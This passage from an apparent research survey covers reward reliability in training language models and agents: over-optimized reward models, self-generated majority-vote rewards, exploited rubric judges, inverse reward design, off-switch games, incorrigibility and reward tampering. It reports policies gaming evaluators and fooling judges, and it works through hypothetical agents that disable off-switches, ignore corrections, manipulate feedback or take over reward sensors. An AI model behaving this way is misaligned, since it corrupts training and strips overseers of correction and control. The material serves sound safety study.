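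Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more than the design of the reward. But the filter is itself a form of outside verification, because it runs every program. The experiment therefore shows that a check on the problems can sometimes make up for a poor check on the answers, not that a model can do without a check against the real world.

The filter also had to be strict. In another test with the agreement reward, the researchers let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. Letting through 5% raised the gap between the model's training reward and its true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new Python problems didn't collapse until the share reached 40%, so someone who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the earlier rise in the gap.

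## What if the only judge is another model or the learner itself?

Trainers can't check an essay or a piece of advice against an answer key or test it by running a program. People can judge some of these responses, but not all of the many thousands that a training run produces. So trainers use a reward model, which learns from a limited number of human judgments and then scores the rest. Some researchers go further and build the reward from the learner's own responses.

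### Why the highest scores are the most doubtful

A reward model is most reliable on responses that resemble its training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that as the policy trains, its responses move further from that data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

The policy also moves towards high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose 100 essays are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top score will then be about 2.5 points too high on average, or about 3.2 points with 1,000 essays. If the errors are larger for some kinds of essay, the top-scoring essay will usually be one of those. When a policy trains long enough on such scores, they can keep rising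 while the true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization of the reward model.

### Three ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models. As with the plant-watering robot's networks, disagreement between them suggests that a case is unfamiliar. The drawback is that training and running several large models takes a lot of compute.

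A single model can instead predict a variance along with each score. This takes less compute, but Seitzer and colleagues found that such a model can predict high variance for a case that is hard to learn but not noisy.

The third option is a conformal interval, a range of scores whose width the trainer calibrates on held-out data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build one as follows:

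1. They train the reward model to divide the range of likely scores into bands of equal probability. With ten bands, each should contain the human score 10% of the time. The middle of the distribution serves as the reward.
2. They take held-out responses that people have already scored. For each response, they start with the narrowest band, then try the narrowest pair of neighboring bands, and so on, until the range contains the human score. They record how many bands this took.
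3. They sort these counts and choose one large enough for 90% of cases. With 99 held-out responses, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new response, the interval is the narrowest run of that many bands. A wide interval means an uncertain score.

If new responses come from the same source as the held-out ones, the interval will contain the human score at least 90% of the time. This is an average over all responses, so the rate could be lower for some kinds, such as poems. The guarantee no longer holds when the policy starts to write things unlike the held-out responses, which is when the trainer needs it most. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift of this kind may make their intervals less reliable.

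They tested the method on three collections of rated responses. For each method of measuring uncertainty, they kept the half of the test responses with the least uncertain scores and calculated the average squared error:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
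| Their conformal intervals | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Every method in the table beat the random half, and the conformal intervals did best, though only by a small margin on two of the three collections. The errors depend both on how well a method predicts scores and on how well it picks out the reliable ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the intervals.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking. However, in their experiments they only use it to predict scores for existing responses, without any reinforcement learning. They leave broader tests of the method to future work.

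### Less weight or a lower score?

A trainer who knows how uncertain each score is can use that information in two ways. Pan and colleagues choose down-weighting, which multiplies each response's advantage by:

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval. The signal variance measures how much the responses in the group truly differ in quality, and its estimate is the variance of the scores minus the average noise variance. The formula for the weight has the same form as the Kalman gain. With a signal variance of 0.09, a response with a noise variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a noise variance of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.1.

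The alternative is pessimism, which lowers the score itself:

pessimistic score = score − k × standard deviation of the noise

Here k sets how cautious the learner is. To compare the two, take a plain essay and a showy one from a group with a mean score of 6.3 and a signal variance of 0.09:

| | Plain essay | Showy essay |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 | 0.9 |
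| Advantage before weighting | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Advantage after weighting | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Pessimistic score (k = 1) | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Down-weighting still encourages the showy essay and discourages the plain one. If the policy writes only these two kinds of essay, it learns to prefer the showy one at about half the speed. With pessimism, it learns to prefer the plain one instead.

Down-weighting can temporarily change which essay training favors when both score above the group's mean. With a mean of 5.5, the weighted advantages are +1.5 for the plain essay and about +0.4 for the showy one. But as the worse essays disappear, the mean rises to between the two scores, and training favors the showy essay again. Down-weighting therefore suits a score that is noisy but right on average, while pessimism also offers some protection if the learner has found the essay because the reward model overrates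 it.

If the showy essay really is better, a pessimistic learner gives up a good style and may never write enough such essays to find out. The result also depends on k, which someone has to choose. In this example, the plain essay wins only if k is above 0.75.

### What a doubtful score still does to its group

Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response scores 8, while a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The four scores average 9, so GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

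If the padded response has a very wide interval, its weight is close to zero, and training no longer encourages it. But the method still counts it fully in an unweighted mean, so the useful response remains below average and training still discourages it. Leaving the padded response out would lower the mean to about 5.3 and give the useful response a positive advantage.

A very uncertain score can even keep the learner from learning anything from its group. The four scores have a variance of about 44. If the padded response's score has a noise variance above 176, the average noise variance exceeds 44 even if the other three scores are exact. The estimated signal variance then falls to almost zero, and the advantages shrink with it.

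The conversion from width to variance also seems to overstate the noise. On a bell curve, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, with 1.645 on either side of the center. Pan and colleagues' formula divides the full width by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large if the errors follow a bell curve. A response that should get a weight of 0.9 would get about 0.69.

### When the judges share a blind spot

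Researchers tried ensembles before conformal intervals. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported that ensembles reduce overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that they don't eliminate it, because the members of an ensemble share errors. If every member overrates long lists, they will all give a long list a high score and disagree little, so pessimism will subtract little and down-weighting will leave the score almost its full weight.

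Using different judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. For comparison, if the errors of every two judges have a correlation of 0.44, averaging nine scores reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent scores. Methods for combining the nine verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

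### Grading by majority vote

When a question has a short answer that nobody has written down, the learner can produce its own label. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, used its most common answer as the label, and rewarded the responses that matched it. They trained models on a test's questions without using the answers, then measured accuracy on the same test.

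Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 math contest and from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC problems. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024. But the Qwen model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gupta and Joshi warn that this model's pretraining data may have included AIME 2024 problems, so some of its gains may come from memorization.

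The majority answer is often wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or it may be right but, by chance, appear less often in the sample than another answer. Drawing more responses helps only with the second cause.

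### How most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

At the start of Zuo and colleagues' training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi, but 92% of the rewards were. To see how this is possible, suppose a model answers a question 20 times. The right answer is 12, but the most common answer is 15:

| Answer | Responses | Reward | Is the reward right? | Advantage |
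|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the majority label) | 3 | 1 | No | +2.38 |
| 12 (the right answer) | 2 | 0 | No | −0.42 |
| Fifteen other wrong answers | 15 | 0 | Yes | −0.42 |

The label is wrong, but 15 of the 20 rewards are right, because most wrong answers also differ from the wrong label and so are correctly marked wrong. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls this the "lucky reward". In its tests, where the model read its rewards as messages, only 16.56% of the labels for AIME 2024 were right, but 71.71% of the rewards were.

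However, a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. In the table, 3 of the 18 wrong responses get a reward of 1 and neither of the 2 right ones does, so J for this question is about −0.17 and training pushes in the wrong direction. J is only slightly negative when few responses give the wrong majority answer, but it falls further as more do.

### Why training collapses while its reward rises

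He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what happens when this training continues. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If the learner fully optimized the majority reward, the new probability would be:

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. The learner then votes again with its new policy, and the process repeats. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 30% would rise to 54%, 76%, 90% and 96%. Real updates cover only part of each step, but He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always giving its first majority answer, provided that this answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely. (The odds keep growing because the calculation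 measures the penalty from the latest policy. A penalty measured from the starting policy would allow only the first step, to 54%.)

The training reward is the share of responses that agree with the majority, so it can reach 100% even if the majority answer is wrong. This kind of training mostly makes the model more confident in the answers it already favored. He et al. tested this by training a small Qwen model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its first answer. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

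They then trained the model with majority votes on about 17,000 math problems. At first it matched or beat a model trained on the true answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on other problems fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. He et al. varied the main training settings and combined the most stable ones, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

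### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays. Rewards based on confidence work with any text. Self-certainty, for example, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its vocabulary, averaged over the response. It doesn't directly measure whether the response is good.

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, and all five eventually failed:

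| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Low uncertainty over tokens (two versions) | Responses became repetitive |

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length, but the model can then raise its average by repeating easily predicted tokens.

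Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every model and subject they tried. Majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining, including a Llama model they had trained on more mathematical text and worked examples. On science questions, a general Qwen model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

### When self-made rewards are safer

When He and colleagues ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on sets of different sizes, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model seems to memorize its answers without changing much else. After training on 32 problems, its policy had moved only about half as far from the starting point as after training on 512. This may be why Zuo and colleagues' training on small test sets worked.

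In an extreme test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its accuracy on two other sets of problems still improved. The model can't have learned this from correct labels. Another group, whose work they cite, suggests that the early gains in such training come from learning the expected answer format.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that majority voting is reliable only while the right answer has the majority. Gupta and Joshi report that in its tests on three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. This could happen if the models became more consistent on problems they already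 solved often.

The same paper tracks the share of responses that agree with the majority and how often the majority answer has changed recently. Both can be measured without knowing the right answer and can show that a vote is unstable, but agreement is just as high when a model is consistently wrong as when it is consistently right.

He and colleagues also suggest using collapse as a test of how much a model will gain from ordinary training with true answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting before collapsing gained more from that training. The test requires the true answers, although they present it as needing no answer key, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct.

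### A few outside checks

The learner's votes can't correct an error that most of its responses share, so the correction has to come from outside. It doesn't have to cover everything. Gupta and Joshi describe three experiments with limited checks:

- **Proving the majority answer.** One method accepted a majority answer only after the proof checker Lean had confirmed it. Across nine tests, three models did about as well as with true answers. For one of them, the two averages were 35.40 and 35.56.
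- **Buying some of the labels.** In another experiment, true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.
- **Adjusting the votes.** A third method checked answers with a software tool and gave more weight to those that passed. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were right, but the method still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the answers that failed made results worse.

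A check can help even if most of the answers it passes are wrong, because it only has to shift the vote toward right answers. Suppose 30% of the answers that pass are right, compared with 10% of those that fail. Giving more weight to the answers that pass then favors right answers. Discarding the answers that fail would lose the right ones among them and might leave too few votes.

The proof check has errors too. Before Lean can check an answer, a program has to translate the problem into formal language, and Gupta and Joshi put the precision of the whole process at 84.5%. The check still helps because its errors have a different source from the model's. As with the detergent test, whether such a check is worth running depends on how often its result would change what the learner does.

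A model can sometimes usefully check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player searches for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a solution can be checked with simple arithmetic. They had a model solve the puzzles and then judge its own solutions. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit them, but they later recovered, and the true reward kept rising. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without that training learned with only one of the two judging prompts they tried. Essays lack this advantage, because judging whether an argument is sound can be as hard as writing it.

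### When the rubric is wrong

For open-ended tasks, trainers often give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The judge checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the share it marks as met. This makes the judge's task more specific, but the reward can now be wrong either because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric contains the wrong criteria.

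Suppose a rubric for medical advice lists five topics to cover but doesn't penalize false statements. A careful answer covers three topics, and a bad one covers all five but invents two facts. Now compare a perfect judge with one that credits 10% of unmet criteria and misses 20% of met ones:

| Judge | Careful answer | Answer with invented facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes errors | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
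| Perfect | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The perfect judge scores the bad answer higher, and by a wider margin. Its uncertainty is also zero, so neither down-weighting nor pessimism would help, and someone has to change the rubric.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that found both kinds of error in training on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. This share didn't grow with a strong judge. But when other judges compared the responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

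The kind of mistake in a rubric also matters. In another study in the survey, reversing the criteria lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out made it decline gradually. Gupta and Joshi compare the first case to a negative J and the second to a small positive one. Better source material can improve a rubric. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models scored 35.9 when trained on rubrics written using reference answers and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

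Stronger judges can also make failures harder to notice. In one experiment, policies learned to exploit every judge that didn't reason before giving its verdict. Against judges that did reason, a policy learned to write responses that also fooled the more capable model the researchers used to measure true quality, so the reward they treated as true was wrong too. That policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing test.

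## Should the learner itself decide how far to trust its reward?

A capable language model may detect that a rubric omits something important, or that a broken program passes a test. It could then decide to give the reward less weight, instead of leaving that decision to the designers of the training algorithm. Whether this is better depends on how good the model's judgment is and what happens when that judgment is wrong.

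### The training algorithm sets the weight

In ordinary policy-gradient training, the designers choose the step size, and the algorithm calculates the advantage from the scores. The policy affects how far a reward moves it only through the probabilities it already gives to its responses.

Suppose a model writes a faulty program and adds a comment that the tests have probably missed a bug. If the program passes and its reward is above its group's average, the update makes both the program and the comment more likely. The model's doubt doesn't change the weight of the reward. A policy can influence only which rewards it receives. For example, a robot that never covers its dirt sensor never gets the false reward of 10 for doing so.

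Some algorithms calculate the weight from learned quantities. HGPQ, for example, estimates the noise in each target, but its designers chose the formula that turns this estimate into a gain. A learner can decide for itself how far to trust a reward only when it reasons about rewards before it acts. A language model that reads its scores as messages can do this, and so can a robot that plans ahead and treats instructions as evidence of what people want.

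### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. The designer wrote the function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence in those situations but poor evidence in others.

Suppose a designer gives a scrubbing robot 1 point for each tile floor it scrubs, −1 for each carpet, and 0 for anything else. She tests it in a home with only tile and carpet. The customer's home also has parquet, which water may ruin. A robot that takes the function literally has no reason to avoid scrubbing the parquet, because doing so scores 0.

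Inverse reward design asks which true rewards could have led the designer to write this function. It assumes that she tends to choose functions that work well in her test environment:

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in the test environment of a robot that follows r̃)

Here r̃ is the function she wrote, r* is a possible true reward function, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each r*. Her function works equally well in the test home whether scrubbing parquet is truly worth 1 or −5, so the 0 she wrote is no evidence of its true value. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot has to know which other functions she could have written and how a robot would behave under each.

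*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown to the agent. In its model, the designer can't tailor the written reward to the environment where the agent will act.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If scrubbing parquet has a 0.9 probability of being worth 1 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −5, its expected reward is 0.4. A robot that maximizes expected reward will scrub the parquet, just as if it knew the value was 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample several reward functions that fit the evidence and plan for the worst of them, so the robot avoids the parquet.

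They tested this in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map contained only dirt and grass besides the target, but 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava, which she had forgotten to penalize. Robots that inferred the true reward entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could classify lava as a target.

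In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the designer's map. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. The written reward relied on one sensor, but relying on the other would have worked just as well on the designer's map, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Their model also assumes that the designer's errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a designer who always errs in the same direction. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

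### When is it worth asking first?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the robot is considering a new detergent, which is worth 1 with a probability of 0.6 and −1 with a probability of 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot asks the tenant, and she judges correctly with probability q, the expected reward is:

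0.6 × q − 0.4 × (1 − q) = q − 0.4

Asking is better than acting alone only if q is above 0.6. Asking a tenant who is always right raises the expected reward to 0.6, while asking one who answers at random lowers it to 0.1.

If the robot's confidence that the detergent is good is p, and p is at least 0.5, acting alone is worth 2p − 1 and asking is worth p + q − 1. The robot should therefore ask only if the tenant is more likely to be right than its own best guess. With a tenant who is right 90% of the time, the values are:

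| Robot's confidence (p) | Act alone | Ask the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person never lowers the expected reward, however confident the robot is. If the person is fallible, a robot that is certain of her preferences will calculate that it does better by disabling the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that learns the person's preferences from what she communicates, and likewise finds that when her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though, since a robot with 95% confidence in the table still does better by acting alone.

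A constant error rate is also too simple, because people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the chance that the person allows an action rise smoothly with its true value, U:

chance of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how error-prone she is. If it is 0.5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 0.1 about 45% of the time, but one worth 1 only 12% of the time. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of asking is:

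σ² × (average rise in her chance of allowing the action per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the value of the information in her decision. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. A self-driving car with a toddler on board has little uncertainty about where to go, and the toddler's decisions carry almost no information, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

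Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the robot then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If it had another source, a robot might disable the switch, gather information from that source, and then decide for itself.

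### Inference against obedience

A robot that learns from many of a person's orders can become better than she is at choosing what she wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot with a correct model of a person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her, and does better if she sometimes gives wrong orders.

Suppose vacuuming is always the right choice for the kitchen, and the tenant orders it 80% of the time and mistakenly orders sweeping the other 20%. An obedient robot makes the right choice 80% of the time. A robot that follows the majority of her last five orders makes the right choice 94% of the time if her mistakes are independent, but it has to disobey some orders to do better than the obedient robot.

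Now suppose the tenant orders sweeping on one day in five because her baby is asleep next to the kitchen, not by mistake. A robot whose model doesn't include the baby will treat those orders as errors and vacuum anyway. It will be right on 80% of days, while the obedient robot will be right every day.

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Robots whose models lacked some features that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features had more ways to make sense of an unexpected order, so they obeyed more than necessary, but they still outperformed the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

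They also suggest a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their test. For each order, it works out what it would do if it inferred the person's preferences from that order alone. If this often differs from what she ordered, her orders don't make sense under the robot's model, and it should keep obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. But it wouldn't reveal the problem with the baby, because a single order to sweep makes sense if the tenant prefers sweeping.

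### When a faulty robot ignores a correction

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot's uncertainty protects people only from mistakes that its model allows for. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows what the risky action is worth. But one robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the two possible values as 2 and 54.

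The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. Her orders can change its belief about which of the two values is right, but it expects a gain under either one. In 5% of games the action loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the other games raise it by only 1.45, so the average is negative.

Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown button:

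| Arrangement | What the faulty robot does when the risky action costs 50 | Average reward the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| The program forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| The program forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids that place | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do the working robots | 0 |

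Another option is to give the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects to get by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

The earlier proofs assume that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model, so they don't apply here, where the judgment that decides whether to accept a correction is itself faulty. The conditions for such a proof can also be demanding. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot that infers preferences will accept shutdown if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything she has observed.

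Milli and colleagues' test for bad models can fail for the same reason. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad action as the same action. It sees the person choose that action every time, concludes that its model predicts her perfectly, and then repeatedly takes the bad action.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that engineers can verify separately, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove it. He uses his numbers to show that a serious failure is possible, but not that it is likely. With the same error rate, the average would be positive if the risky action lost fewer than about 29 points.

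### Telling a reward from what it stands for

Everitt and colleagues' Bayesian agent could fail because false rewards looked exactly like true ones. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent can go wrong even if every reward its designers send is accurate.

In an article reprinted by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is, from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by either the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because the two have always been equal so far.

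A rational agent may therefore run an experiment. It holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera:

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The result rules out the designers' intended explanation, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently powerful agent would keep taking energy and other resources to protect the camera, which would threaten human survival.

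Careful inference leads the agent to the camera, so it doesn't protect against this failure. The agent has correctly worked out what determines its reward, but it mistakenly treats that reward as the goal, when the designers meant it as information about something else.

The argument assumes that the agent plans over the long term, considers both explanations plausible, and can test them without risking much reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that plan only a short way ahead, imitate people, or avoid risk, but have concerns about each.

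In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts ask why designers can't simply tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen answers that nobody has a clear way to turn such a sentence into a program that selects the right actions. His answer is weaker now that language models follow many written instructions, but their developers trained them to do so partly with rewards.

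In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a different design, called current-RF optimization. The agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards. This doesn't solve the problem with the piece of paper, which changes the reward function's inputs and leaves the function itself alone.

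### Do trained policies pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training an agent with rewards does not necessarily make it want rewards. A policy-gradient update makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. The update formula contains no instruction to seek reward, and the policy may learn to clean rooms without ever representing the reward. If the policy has never put paper in front of the camera, no update has reinforced that action.

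A later note limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, such as PPO. Cohen and colleagues' agent does, so the two arguments mostly concern different systems. The dispute is about which kind future systems will resemble. According to a forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

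*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence that a trained language model can learn about its evaluator as something separate from the task. In a coding environment, models visibly exploited the evaluator only once they could also predict what it would accept. Training to follow instructions appeared to strengthen this ability, while safety behavior partly prevented it from leading to exploitation. This doesn't show that a model pursues reward for its own sake, and the result comes from a single environment.

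### Inference, deference and outside control

The main argument for letting a system infer what people want is that their orders and rewards are often wrong. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) adds that obedience is an insufficient goal because people's preferences conflict. If one roommate orders the robot to vacuum and the other orders it to stop, it can't obey both. But a system that infers its goals from people may gain by influencing them. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* notes that earlier researchers had raised this concern and extends it to several assistants that might manipulate one another's goals.

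Milli and colleagues favor inference in the long term, but want robots to err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. Designers could start with full obedience and gradually allow more independent decisions, but they would still have to decide when obedience should give way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. An earlier definition by Thornley required that an agent neither prevent nor cause its shutdown button being pressed. The 2026 paper drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

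With Carey's module, the agent doesn't make the final decision. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two other approaches that don't rely on the agent's judgment about what people want. Designers can adjust the rewards so that the agent is indifferent to shutdown, or build an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen. Q-learning already does something similar, because it calculates values as if the agent will always be able to take the best action later.

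Outside control also has a drawback. If the designers trust a faulty verifier, the algorithm will reinforce the verifier's mistakes even when the model could have pointed them out. As a compromise, the model could report suspicious scores while someone else sets the weight. But if the designers dropped every failing score that the model reported, training would discourage only unreported failures, and the model could learn to report every failure. To prevent this, a person could inspect the reported cases and drop only the scores that turn out to be wrong.
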